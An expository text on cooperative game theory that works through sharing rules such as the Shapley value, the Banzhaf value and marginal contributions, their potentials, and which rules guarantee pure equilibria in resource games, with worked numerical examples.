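Firms that form a cartel affect their competitors' profits. Casajus and colleagues consider four identical firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. The firms can merge into cartels, and a firm that stays on its own counts as a cartel of one. With m cartels in the market, each earns a profit proportional to 1/(m + 1)². If a single cartel of all four firms earns 900, each of two cartels earns 400, each of three earns 225, and each of four earns 144. When all four firms are separate and two of firm 1's rivals merge, firm 1's profit rises from 144 to 225.

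The worth of a set now depends on how the other players are grouped, which makes the recursion for the potential ambiguous. The recursion needs the potential of the game without player i, but the data do not include what the others would produce without i. Suppose we remove firm 4 and want to know what firm 1 earns when firms 2 and 3 have merged. In the original game, firm 1 earned 225 if firm 4 stood alone and 400 if firm 4 belonged to the cartel with firms 2 and 3.

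Dutta, Ehlers and Kar (2010), in *Externalities, potential, value and consistency*, use the potential to define a value for games with externalities. When a player is removed, a restriction operator combines the possible worths of a coalition into one worth for the smaller game. If the order in which players are removed does not matter, the operator has a corresponding potential, and each player receives the potential of the full game minus the potential of the game without that player.

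Many rules meet this condition. Casajus and colleagues argue for one in which the removed player joins each remaining outsider with equal probability, or stays alone with that same probability. Firm 1 then earns 225/3 + 400 × 2/3 = 341.67 in the game without firm 4. Under this rule, the potential can still be interpreted as the expected total output of randomly formed teams. A removed firm also stays in the market, so the other three firms earn 400 as a cartel in the game without firm 4, although they would earn 900 if firm 4 did not exist.

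A smaller example, which Casajus and colleagues take from Eric Maskin, has three players who can produce a public good. If all three act alone, they produce nothing. If two cooperate, the third gets 9 on its own. Players 1 and 2 together produce 12, players 1 and 3 produce 13, players 2 and 3 produce 14, and all three produce 24. In the games that remain after players are removed, a single player's worth is the average of 0 and 9.

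| Players left | Worth | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| any single player | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| {1,2} | 12 | (12 + 9)/2 = 10.5 |
| {1,3} | 13 | (13 + 9)/2 = 11 |
| {2,3} | 14 | (14 + 9)/2 = 11.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 24 | (24 + 10.5 + 11 + 11.5)/3 = 19 |

The shares are 19 − 11.5 = 7.5, 19 − 11 = 8 and 19 − 10.5 = 8.5. If removed players always stay alone instead, single players have a worth of 0 and the potential of the full set falls to 14.5. The shares stay the same because the worths of all three single players fall equally. Casajus and colleagues print shares of 43/6, 44/6 and 45/6 for this alternative, but these add up to 22 instead of 24.

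A participation game that pays such shares has an exact potential, by the same argument as before. This follows from the definition of the potential, not from an equilibrium theorem in either paper. However, the payments match the worth only on average, and only if the outsiders group themselves at random in the assumed way. Under the rule of Casajus and colleagues, for example, someone who takes part alone receives 4.5 but produces either 0 or 9. If everyone who stays out is sure to remain alone, the worth depends only on who takes part, and the ordinary HMC potential applies.

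The argument fails when the players choose their own groups. Suppose the three players choose among three identical workshops, and those who choose the same one cooperate. They divide their group's worth by the Shapley value, calculated as if members who left would stay alone. Pairs then split their worth equally, the members of the full group receive 7.5, 8 and 8.5, and a player alone keeps whatever the workshop produces.

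If everyone starts apart and player 3 joins player 2, player 3 gains 7 and the potential at their workshop also rises by 7. But the worth at player 1's workshop rises from 0 to 9, although player 3 neither joined nor left it, so the sum of the potentials rises by 16. If the cooperation between players 2 and 3 had instead lowered the worth at player 1's workshop from 0 to −9, the sum would have fallen by 2 despite player 3's gain. The proof for resource games relied on the potential staying the same at every workshop that the moving player neither joins nor leaves.

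A pure equilibrium still exists with Maskin's numbers, in which players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 gets 9 alone. We now change one number so that player 1 gets nothing when the other two cooperate.

| Grouping | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 | A profitable move |
|---|---|---|
| all apart | 0, 0, 0 | player 3 joins player 2 for 7 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 6, 6, 9 | player 2 joins player 3 for 7 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 6.5, 9, 6.5 | player 3 joins player 2 for 7 |
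| {2,3} and {1} | 0, 7, 7 | player 1 joins them for 7.5 |
| all together | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | player 2 leaves for 9 |

No grouping is stable, so no potential of any kind can exist. The instability arises because the workshops affect one another. Without those effects, the sharing rule, which distributes exactly what each workshop produces, would guarantee an equilibrium.

*Balanced Contributions in Networks and Games with Externalities* (2026) examines players connected by links, where each connected group divides exactly what it produces. Without externalities, a Shapley value adapted to the network satisfies balanced contributions for every pair of players. With externalities, the paper's rule satisfies the condition for directly linked pairs but not for all pairs. A participation game has an exact potential only if the condition holds for every pair, so this rule does not guarantee one. The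 paper also proves that when each connected group must divide exactly what it produces, no rule can satisfy both balanced contributions and Myerson's fairness condition, which requires two players to gain equally from the link between them.

### A continuum of players

One driver more or less hardly changes the traffic on a busy road. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) explains that economists often model such situations with a continuum of individually negligible players, because this approximates large finite games well and simplifies the mathematics. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to a continuum in 1974. Hart and Monderer (1997), in *Potentials and Weighted Values of Non-Atomic Games*, proved that suitable classes of differentiable games have exactly one potential, which yields the Aumann–Shapley value. They also extended the approach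 to unequal weights.

If there are finitely many types of player, we can calculate the potential directly. Let x_k be the quantity of type k that takes part and f(x) the worth, with f(0) = 0. The difference P(S) − P(S without i) becomes a derivative of a function F, and budget balance becomes

the sum over k of x_k ∂F/∂x_k = f(x).

The solution with F(0) = 0 is

F(x) = ∫₀¹ f(tx)/t dt.

This is the continuous form of letting players leave a room one at a time and adding up the worth per head. Differentiating gives the share of a player of type k:

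∂F/∂x_k = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_k)(tx) dt.

Each player receives their marginal contribution, averaged over all population sizes from zero to full, with the mix of types held fixed. The mix can be held fixed because the players who have arrived so far in a very large population are almost always a representative sample, although the first to arrive in a finite game may be an unusual mix.

If the worth depends only on a total load, the players share it in proportion to the load they bring. Neyman derives this from symmetry and efficiency. In the earlier road example, the total cost was x³ and the drivers had weights 1 and 2. The light driver's Shapley share was 10, and the proportional share was 9. If we replace each driver with n drivers of 1/n the weight, the light drivers' Shapley shares add up to 9 + 1/n. With 100 drivers of each kind, the light drivers pay 9.01 in total, almost exactly the proportional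 share.

The same kind of convergence holds when payoffs are not transferable. In the first part of *Egalitarian Solutions of Large Games*, Hart and Mas-Colell use partial differential equations to construct egalitarian solutions for a continuum of players. In the second part (1995), they prove that the egalitarian solutions and potentials of finite games converge to those of the continuum as the number of players grows.

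Hart and Monderer's theorem is about dividing a worth, not about what players choose, and the connection to equilibrium comes from a different literature. *Large Population Potential Games* (Sandholm, 2009) studies populations in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each action. A potential for such a game is a function whose derivatives give the differences in payoff between actions. In the simplest version, the derivatives are the payoffs themselves. New players who choose action b must then affect the payoff of action a exactly as new players who choose a affect the payoff of b, which is the continuous form of balanced contributions.

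Combining the two theories extends the proof for resource games to a continuum of players. Let players receive Aumann–Shapley shares at every resource, and let Φ be the sum of the resources' potentials. If a small quantity of players of one type switches from action a to action b, Φ changes by that quantity times the difference in payoff, plus an error that becomes negligible as the quantity shrinks. So nobody gains by switching at a maximum of Φ. A maximum exists if the potentials are smooth, because the possible distributions of players over actions form a closed and bounded set. Such a maximum is a pure equilibrium in the sense that each player picks a single action.

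For roads, this means that proportional shares guarantee an equilibrium with every continuous cost function. Harks and Klimm's counterexamples for finite games depend on players large enough to change a road's cost noticeably by moving to it.

A potential matters less for existence when there is a continuum of players, because if payoffs are continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium even without a potential. For example, when two large populations are matched at random to play matching pennies, there is an equilibrium in which half of each population shows heads. A potential does give a reason to expect players to reach an equilibrium. Sandholm points out that under many plausible processes in which actions with higher payoffs spread, the potential keeps rising and play approaches the set of equilibria.

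Requiring differentiability also excludes a cable with a fixed price. With n users and a price of 60, the potential in costs is 60(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), which grows without limit as n increases. The integral of 60/t in the formula for F is also infinite, so a cable that any positive quantity of users must pay for in full has no potential in the continuum, although it has one for every finite number of users.

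## Rules that pay out more or less than the worth

A sharing rule can guarantee a pure equilibrium without dividing exactly what the players produce. The simplest example is the marginal-contribution rule, which pays each player the whole difference that their presence makes. The sum of the shares that a rule pays when the players in S take part is its distributed payoff, W'(S). For the standard three-player example, the marginal-contribution rule pays these amounts:

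| Players present | Worth | Marginal contributions | Distributed payoff W' |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {2} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 4, 2 | 6 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 6, 2 | 8 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 7, 3, 3 | 13 |

When all three players take part, someone else, such as the owner of the resource, has to add 2. When only players 1 and 2 take part, the owner keeps 2.

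Dividends explain both cases. Player i's marginal contribution to S is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S that contain i. The rule therefore pays each member of a set T the full dividend of T, so that dividend is paid |T| times. Players 1 and 2 each bear the whole loss of 2 they cause each other, and each of the three players receives the whole gain of 3 from working together.

For some kinds of worth, the error always has the same sign. Worths are submodular if a newcomer never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. If the players of S arrive one at a time, the amounts they add sum to v(S). With submodular worths, each player adds at least their marginal contribution, which is what they would add by arriving last, so the marginal contributions never sum to more than v(S). If a newcomer never adds less to a set than to any of its subsets, the marginal contributions never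 sum to less than v(S).

### The total worth as a game potential

Under the marginal-contribution rule, a player's share at a resource is the amount the player adds to that resource's worth. When a player switches actions, their payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as the total worth of all the resources. This makes the total worth an exact potential, so a profile that maximizes it is a pure equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues express this as a price of stability of 1. The price of stability is like the price of anarchy, but it measures the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

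In a participation game, the potential is the worth minus the outside payoffs that the participants give up. With outside payoffs of 3.8, 2.5 and 2.5, Shapley shares led players 1 and 2 to join, for a total of 10.5 including player 3's outside payoff. Under the marginal-contribution rule, player 2 would get only 2 for joining player 1, less than the outside payoff of 2.5, and so would stay out. Only player 1 joins in one equilibrium, and all three players join in the other. Both equilibria yield a total of 11, the highest possible, once we subtract the deficit of 2 in the second.

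In the multicast example, the deficit can be the entire 63 that the trunk line costs. A household alone on the trunk pays the full amount, but if two or more share it, none of them adds to its cost, so nobody pays anything. It is now an equilibrium for all three households to use the trunk, and this arrangement has the lowest possible total cost. The three private lines are also an equilibrium, even though they cost 110 in total, because the first household to switch to the trunk would pay 63.

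### Every such potential is an HMC potential

Suppose a rule's shares are the differences of some function P, so that f(i,S) = P(S) − P(S without i). We can subtract a constant from P to make P(empty set) = 0. The differences within S add up to W'(S) by the definition of W'. So P meets both requirements for the HMC potential, with W' in place of v. Only one function does, so P is the HMC potential of W' and the rule is the Shapley value of W'.

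The marginal-contribution rule has v as its potential, so v must be the HMC potential of the distributed payoffs in the table above. For the full set, the recursion gives (13 + 8 + 8 + 4)/3 = 11, which matches v.

This theorem is the main result of *Potentials in Cooperative TU-Games* (Calvo and Santos, 1997), which also treats a continuum of players with finitely many types. Casajus and Huettner note in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games* (2017) that a rule is the Shapley value of its own distributed payoff exactly when it satisfies balanced contributions.

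Scaling all the payments so that they add up to the worth removes the deficit of the marginal-contribution rule. In the full set, multiplying 7, 3 and 3 by 11/13 gives 5.92, 2.54 and 2.54. The scaled rule is budget-balanced, so its distributed payoff is v, and by the theorem it can have a potential only if it pays the Shapley shares of v. Those shares are 6, 3 and 2, so scaling removes the potential that guaranteed an equilibrium.

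The existence of an equilibrium does not depend on budget balance. The proof for resource games assumes only that the shares at each resource are differences of some function, so the resources may use different rules. For example, one workshop could pay marginal contributions and another Shapley shares, and the sum of their potentials would still be an exact potential of the whole game.

Without budget balance, however, the worths no longer determine the rule. With three players, a designer can choose any number as the payoff distributed to each of the seven non-empty sets of players, and each choice of seven numbers gives a different rule with an exact potential. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the rule must guarantee an equilibrium in every resource game, the designer's only other choices are weights and priority classes.

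### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, best known as a measure of voting power, also averages marginal contributions, but over sets instead of orders of arrival. For player i in S, we form a random coalition by including each other member of S with probability 1/2. Player i's value is the expected amount that i adds to this coalition. When S is the full set, player 1 adds 6, 4, 6 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 5.75. Players 2 and 3 receive 2.75 and 1.75, so the total is 10.25, which leaves 0.75 of the worth undistributed.

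In voting, the total can also be too large. Under majority rule with three members, each member decides the outcome if exactly one of the other two is in the coalition, which has probability 1/2. The three values add up to 1.5, although the worth of the full set is 1. If a motion needs unanimity, each value is 1/4 and the total is 0.75.

Dragan characterized the Banzhaf value by a potential in *New mathematical properties of the Banzhaf value* (1996). For a set S with s members, this potential is the sum of the worths of all subsets of S, divided by 2^(s−1). In the example, it is (6 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 11)/4 = 10.75 for all three players and (4 + 2 + 4)/2 = 5 without player 1. The difference, 5.75, is player 1's Banzhaf value.

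The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the marginal-contribution rule are all semivalues. A semivalue pays each player the expected amount that they add to a random coalition, where the probability of a coalition depends only on its size. Carreras and Giménez (2009), in *Semivalues*, show that each semivalue gives every member of a set T with t members the same portion p_t of T's dividend. The dividend is therefore multiplied by p_t in the rule's potential and by t p_t in the total payoff distributed.

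| Rule | Portion p_t | Shares in the full set | Distributed payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own worth only | 1 if t = 1, otherwise 0 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 1/t | 6, 3, 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(t−1) | 5.75, 2.75, 1.75 | 10.25 | 10.75 |
| Marginal contributions | 1 | 7, 3, 3 | 13 | 11 |

The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose payoffs always sum to the worth, because this requires t p_t = 1 for every t. The marginal-contribution rule is the only semivalue whose potential always equals the worth.

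All four rules can be described using one number α, the probability that each other participant is in the random coalition, independently of the rest. A player completes T when the other t − 1 members are all in the coalition, which has probability α^(t−1). Setting α to 0 gives the first rule in the table, 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value and 1 gives marginal contributions. If we first draw α uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of α^(t−1) is 1/t, which gives the Shapley value. Guillermo Owen found this formula in 1972.

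### What budget balance contributes

The semivalues are only some of the rules with a potential. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, describe all the linear ones. A rule is linear if its shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of its shares in each game. They keep the set of players fixed and represent an absent player as one who never adds anything. Then a linear rule has a potential exactly when, for each set of players T, it gives every member of T the same portion of T's dividend. The portion can be any number, even a negative one, and can differ between sets of the same size.

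Rules with potentials can therefore treat interchangeable players differently. Suppose a rule gives players 1 and 3 half each of the dividend of {1,3} but distributes none of the dividend of {2,3}. Players 1 and 2 may then receive different shares even if they add the same amount to every coalition.

A potential doesn't require linearity either. One of Abe and Nakada's examples is a rule that squares all the worths and pays the Shapley values of the resulting game. The three players would receive 65, 31 and 25, for a total of 121. This is far more than their joint worth, but games that use the rule still have pure equilibria.

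Abe and Nakada use this setting to explain why budget balance leaves only the Shapley value. A potential provides most of Shapley's four conditions by itself:

1. If a player never adds anything, removing the player leaves the game unchanged. The potential does not change either, so the player receives nothing.
2. In a unanimity game of T, multiplied by any number, removing any member of T reduces all worths to zero. The potential changes by the same amount whichever member leaves, so all members receive equal shares.
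3. The recursion computes the potential from the distributed payoffs. If the total paid in a sum of two games is always the sum of the totals, the same is therefore true of the potentials, and hence of each player's share.

Budget balance makes the total payout equal to the worth, and worths add up across games, so step 3 applies. Steps 1 and 2 then imply that the members of T split each dividend equally, so the rule is the Shapley value.

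Step 1 depends on keeping the set of players fixed. If players can really leave, a rule can pay every participant, including those who add nothing, their Shapley value plus a bonus of 1. This rule still has a potential, namely the HMC potential plus the number of participants. In a participation game, the bonus has the same effect on choices as lowering everyone's outside payoff by 1.

### Turning Shapley shares into marginal contributions

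Since Shapley shares are differences of the HMC potential, they are also the marginal contributions in a different cooperative game, whose worths are the values of that potential. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues state the connection in terms of dividends. The Shapley shares of W' equal the marginal contributions to another worth function W'' if and only if, for every set T,

dividend of T in W' = |T| × dividend of T in W''.

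The condition is sufficient because the Shapley value gives each member of T the left-hand side divided by |T|, and the marginal-contribution rule gives each member the dividend in W''. It is also necessary, because if it failed for some sets, the two rules would give different shares when exactly the players in a smallest such T take part.

In the three-player example, the dividends of the pairs in W'' are −1, 0 and −1, and the dividend of the full set is 1. The resulting worths are the HMC potentials computed earlier.

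When players have weights and priority classes, we divide the dividend of T by the total weight of its highest-priority members instead of by |T|. If there is only one class, the potential is W''(S). If there are several, W'' is the function Q that gives the components of the potential for priority classes.

Gopalakrishnan also concludes that if a designer fixes W'' and pays each player a weight times their marginal contribution, the weights don't affect the set of equilibria. They multiply each player's payoff by a positive constant, which doesn't change which actions the player prefers. A designer who cares only about efficiency can therefore set all the weights to 1. But this holds only if the weights scale the whole payoff, including any outside payoff. In the standard example, player 2's marginal contribution from joining player 1 is 2, so player 2 prefers the outside payoff of 2.5.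 If a weight of 2 applied only to the marginal contribution, player 2 would receive 4 and join. The weights also matter if the rule must be budget-balanced, since W'' then changes with them.

Casajus and Huettner (2018) relate the two rules in another way. Player 1's marginal contribution of 7 is the sum of a Shapley share of 6 and an indirect contribution of 1, because player 1's presence raises the combined Shapley shares of players 2 and 3 from 4 to 5. For player 3, the two parts are 2 and 1. The parts always add up to the marginal contribution because the Shapley shares add up to the worth. Casajus and Huettner prove that the Shapley value is the only rule with a potential that splits marginal contributions in this way.

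Applying the same operation to the Shapley value gives a rule that pays each member of T the value of T's dividend divided by |T|². The shares in the full set are 5.83, 3.33 and 1.83, which add up to 11, the HMC potential. The next rule divides by |T|³, and so on.

### What the shares cost to compute

A marginal contribution depends on only two worths, v(S) and v(S without i), so computing it for every participant in a set S of 20 takes 21 worths. The Shapley share of one participant depends on the worths of all 1,048,575 non-empty subsets of S, and each of these worths may itself be the solution of a difficult optimization problem. Shapley shares are easier to compute in some games, such as those where the worth depends only on the number of participants and everyone therefore receives an equal share.

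Converting to marginal contributions moves most of this work to the beginning. One computes W'' once for every set, and each later share takes two lookups and a subtraction. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues present this as a preprocessing step. It helps when the same players share the same resource many times, but the table of W'' values doubles in size with each additional player, so it is impractical for 60 players.

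A designer could also estimate Shapley shares from a random sample of orders. Gopalakrishnan warns that the estimates may not be the Shapley values of any worth function, in which case the game is only close to having a potential and may have only approximate equilibria. The designer can avoid this by estimating the potential instead and paying the exact differences between the estimates, as long as each set gets the same estimate every time it comes up. Suppose the estimate for the full set is 11.3 instead of 11 and all the others are correct. The players then receive 6.3, 3.3 and 2.3, which is 0.9 more than the worth in total, but the game still has an exact potential.

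Between these extremes, the trade-off between computation and budget balance is largely unexplored. Gopalakrishnan suggests replacing a submodular worth function with the closest one that depends only on the number of participants. Shapley shares would then be trivial to compute, and the distance between the two functions would bound the budget error.

### What a balanced budget costs in efficiency

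Suppose three players can each work on a shared project, worth 6 no matter how many take part, or at a private job worth 1.90. The best arrangement has one player on the project and two at private jobs.

| Players on the project | Total worth | Sum of the HMC potentials |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| one | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| two | 7.90 | 10.90 |
| three | 6 | 11 |

With Shapley shares, the players on the project split the 6 equally. Even the third to join receives 2, more than 1.90, so the only equilibrium has all three on the project and a total of 6. Under the marginal-contribution rule, a player alone on the project receives 6, but two or more receive nothing because the project would still yield 6 if any one of them left. Every equilibrium therefore has exactly one player on the project. In equilibrium the rule distributes exactly what the players produce, but it would leave the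 whole 6 undistributed if two players worked on the project.

With n players and private jobs worth just under 1/n of the project, the optimum is almost 2 − 1/n times the total in the only equilibrium under Shapley shares. This matches the upper bound for submodular profits in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*. Unequal weights don't help, because we can set the worth of each private job just below that player's weighted share in the full set. As the number of players grows, the best equilibrium falls toward half of the optimum.

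Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute this factor of two to Marden and Wierman's *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (2013). That paper proves that no local, scalable and budget-balanced rule can guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. It also shows how to avoid this limit by adding a state, an extra variable that the payoffs can depend on.

Marginal contributions avoid the problem for the best equilibrium but not for the worst. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), the central reference for worst-case guarantees is Vetta's 2002 work on submodular worths. If extra participants also never lower the worth, the total in any equilibrium is at least half of the optimum. The proof compares an equilibrium with an optimal profile:

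1. Add every player's optimal action to the equilibrium while keeping the equilibrium actions in place. The total worth is then at least the optimum, since extra participants never lower it.
2. By submodularity, this raises the total worth by no more than the sum of what the players would receive by switching alone to their optimal actions.
3. In equilibrium, no player would receive more by switching, so this sum is at most the sum of their current payoffs.
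4. With submodular worths, the current payoffs add up to at most the current total worth. The optimum is therefore at most twice that total.

The bound is tight even for two players. Suppose workshops A and B each produce 1 if anyone is there. Player 1 can choose either workshop, and player 2 can choose A or stay at home and get nothing. If player 1 is at A and player 2 stays at home, neither gains by moving under the marginal-contribution rule, and the total is 1 when it could be 2. With Shapley shares, player 2 would join A for 1/2 and player 1 would then move to B, so the only equilibrium is optimal.

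*Compensation Design* studies payments that must stay within a budget for every set of participants, where Shapley-based sharing may leave no pure equilibrium. When the players are machines or programs, the payoffs are often just numbers that steer their choices, and nobody has to finance them. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) argues that requiring budget balance is then unwarranted. Several earlier papers had found that the Shapley value gives the best price of anarchy among budget-balanced rules, but rules outside this class can do better. The 2017 paper also finds a trade-off between the price of anarchy and the price of stability, so a designer may have to accept a worse best equilibrium to improve the worst one.

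## Which sharing rules guarantee an equilibrium in every game

Here, a sharing rule is safe if every resource game that uses it has a pure equilibrium. The Shapley value, with or without weights and priority classes, and the marginal-contribution rule are safe, but equal and proportional division are not. Between 2010 and 2014, computer scientists proved that no quite different formula is safe, which rules out finding one that is also fairer or easier to compute.

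### Links with a fixed price

Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant (2010), in *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria*, considered a designer who decides how the users of each network link split its cost. If a link has a fixed price, its worth is v(S) = −1 for every non-empty set S of users, in suitable units. They proved that, for this worth function, the only budget-balanced rules that guarantee an equilibrium in every game are the generalized weighted Shapley values. Marden and Wierman proved the parallel result for revenues.

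A fixed price has a dividend of −1 for sets with an odd number of players and 1 for sets with an even number. Because none of these dividends is zero, a fixed price restricts the rule severely, and how the rule splits the price between each pair of players determines all the other shares.

Designers usually know the worths they are dealing with, and the 2010 result does not apply if those worths are unlike a fixed price. In 2011, Gopalakrishnan showed an intermediate result for strictly submodular worths, where a newcomer always adds less to a larger set. For these worths, only weighted Shapley values are both safe and budget-balanced. Here "weighted Shapley values" must include rules with several priority classes, since these are also safe.

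### The theorem for any given worths

The general theorem starts from any collection of worth functions, with a sharing rule attached to each. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2014 that two statements are equivalent:

- every resource game whose resources have worths from the collection, and use the attached rules, has a pure equilibrium;
- there is one weight system such that every attached rule is the generalized weighted Shapley value, with that weight system, of its own distributed payoff.

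The collection can be as small as a single worth function, so knowing the worths in advance doesn't widen the choice of sharing rules. The players are fixed, but "every resource game" includes games with any number of resources, any number of copies of the same resource, and any lists of permitted actions. Gopalakrishnan gives the example of students choosing research projects, where each student's background and ability to handle several tasks determine which combinations of projects they can take on. The first statement requires an equilibrium whatever these combinations are.

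In the second statement, the whole collection must share one weight system, but the distributed payoff can differ for each worth function. A designer who needs budget balance must distribute the worth itself, and can then choose only the weights and the priority classes.

The theorem covers local rules, under which a player's share at a resource depends only on that resource's worth function and on which players are there. Two resources with the same worth function must also use the same rule. Players may have private resources with fixed payoffs.

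Counting parameters shows roughly how much the theorem excludes. With three players and one worth function, a rule consists of twelve shares, while a safe rule with a single priority class has nine parameters, namely seven distributed payoffs and two ratios between weights. With ten players, a rule consists of 5,120 shares, but a safe rule of this kind has only 1,023 + 9 = 1,032 parameters.

The second statement implies the first because of the potentials in the previous sections. To prove the converse, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues construct a game without a pure equilibrium for each way a rule can violate the second statement.

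The proof begins by replacing the worth with the distributed payoff. This doesn't change anyone's choices, because the worth affects players only through their shares. Every rule balances the budget for its own distributed payoff, so it is enough to prove that every safe budget-balanced rule is a generalized weighted Shapley value. In the rest of the proof, worths and dividends are those of the distributed payoff.

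### Whether to meet and where to meet

Two small games do most of the remaining work. In the two-site game, there are two identical resources. Players i and j each choose one, and the other members of a set S use both. If i and j choose the same resource, they receive f(i,S) and f(j,S) there. If they separate, they receive f(i, S without j) and f(j, S without i). Suppose that i gains from j's presence and j loses from i's. Then i follows j whenever they are apart, and j leaves whenever they are together, as in matching pennies. Under a safe rule, the two changes

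f(i,S) − f(i, S without j) and f(j,S) − f(j, S without i)

therefore cannot have opposite signs. Balanced contributions, the condition for an exact potential, requires them to be equal.

For two players and one worth function, the condition on signs is enough to prove the theorem. Budget balance makes the two changes add up to the dividend of {1,2}. If their signs are not opposite, each player receives a non-negative fraction of that dividend, and every such split is a generalized weighted Shapley value.

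The same condition excludes the scaled marginal contributions from the previous section. In the standard three-player example, suppose player 1 works at two identical workshops, and players 2 and 3 each choose one of them. If players 2 and 3 choose the same workshop, each receives 2.54. If they choose different workshops, player 2 receives 2.67 and player 3 receives 2. Player 2 therefore gains by moving away from player 3, and player 3 gains by joining player 2, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

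The other game has four sites in a square. Player i chooses north or south, player j chooses west or east, and each uses both sites on the chosen side. They always meet at exactly one site. The northwest and southeast sites are identical, and so are the northeast and southwest sites. Each player therefore always uses one site of each kind, and their choices affect only the kind of site where they meet. Either player can change that kind by switching sides. If i prefers to meet at one kind of site and j at the other, there is no pure equilibrium.

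We first use these games to show that a safe rule gives nothing to players who do not contribute. A player contributes to S if some subset of S that includes the player has a non-zero dividend. Suppose a safe rule gives a positive share in S to a player i who does not contribute. The worth of S would be the same without i, so some other player j must receive less in S than in the set without i. The proof is by induction on the size of the set, so we can assume that i receives nothing in the set without j. Player i then gains from j's presence and j loses from i's, which the two-site game rules out. If i's share is negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

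Non-contributors might still affect how the contributors divide the worth. Suppose that their presence raises j's share and lowers i's, and that they are at two opposite corners of the square, while the other contributors are at all four sites. Player j then wants to meet where the non-contributors are, and player i wants to meet elsewhere. A rule that guarantees an equilibrium in every game must therefore ignore non-contributors altogether.

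### Four players and five rules

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues follow five rules through the proof in an example with four players, who produce 5, 3, 0 and 3 alone. Some groups also cause joint losses, which are their negative dividends. For example, players 1, 2 and 4 together produce 5 + 3 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 7, because the groups {1,2} and {1,2,4} each cause a loss of 2. Rules B, C and D balance the budget and differ only in how they divide these losses.

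| Players who cause the loss | Loss | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67, 1.33, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

The remaining rule is equal division, which is not in the table because it does not divide the losses separately. It already fails the requirement on non-contributors. Players 3 and 4 produce 3 together, all of it due to player 4, but equal division gives each of them 1.50. If these two players choose between two identical workshops, they receive 0 and 3 when apart. Player 3 then gains by joining player 4, and player 4 gains by moving away, so no choice of workshops is an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues refer to the square game here, but their version needs two contributing players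 and {3,4} has only one.

The next step of the proof shows that a safe rule must divide each dividend separately, in fixed non-negative portions. These can be calculated one set at a time, starting with the smallest. Player i's share in T, minus what i receives from the dividends of smaller sets, is the amount i receives from T's dividend. Dividing that amount by T's dividend gives i's portion. The portions add up to 1 because of budget balance.

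Two things can still go wrong, and equal division in the four-player example illustrates both:

- The portions may not reproduce the shares in sets whose own dividend is zero. Players 1 and 4 have no joint dividend, so they should receive 5 and 3 together, as they do apart. Equal division gives them 4 each.
- A portion may be negative. When players 1 and 3 meet, they cause a loss of 3. Under equal division, player 1's payoff falls from 5 to 1 while player 3's rises from 0 to 1, so player 1's portion is 4/3 and player 3's is −1/3.

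In both cases one player gains from the meeting and the other loses, so the two-site game has no equilibrium. For larger sets T, the game must separate the dividend of T from those of its subsets. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do this by adding copies of resources with fewer players present, placed at opposite corners of the square so that the smaller dividends cancel.

### The same ratio in every dividend

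Rules B, C and D divide every dividend in non-negative portions, but a safe rule must also divide different dividends consistently. If two players i and j both belong to T and T', then

(i's portion of T) × (j's portion of T') = (i's portion of T') × (j's portion of T).

The two players must split every dividend they share in the same ratio, whether the dividends come from the same worth function or from different ones in the collection. Writing the condition with products instead of ratios allows for portions of zero.

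Rule C violates this condition. Players 1 and 2 bear the loss of {1,2} equally, but player 2 bears twice as much of the loss of {1,2,4} as player 1. The following game has no equilibrium under rule C. The northwest and southeast sites have two workshops each. The northeast and southwest sites have one each, and player 4 always works at those two sites. All six workshops have the same worth function. Player 1 chooses north or south, and player 2 chooses west or east.

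Player 1 receives 5 at any workshop without player 2. If player 2 is present, player 1 receives 4 without player 4 and 3.33 with player 4. Player 2 receives 3 if player 1 is absent. If player 1 is present, player 2 receives 2 without player 4 and 0.67 with player 4.

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | A profitable move, with the new payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
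| north, west | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | player 1 goes south, 13.33 |
| south, west | 3.33 + 5 + 5 = 13.33 | 0.67 + 3 + 3 = 6.67 | player 2 goes east, 7 |
| south, east | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | player 1 goes north, 13.33 |
| north, east | 3.33 + 5 + 5 = 13.33 | 0.67 + 3 + 3 = 6.67 | player 2 goes west, 7 |

The last move leads back to the first row. Player 4 has no choice to make and receives 3 at each workshop throughout.

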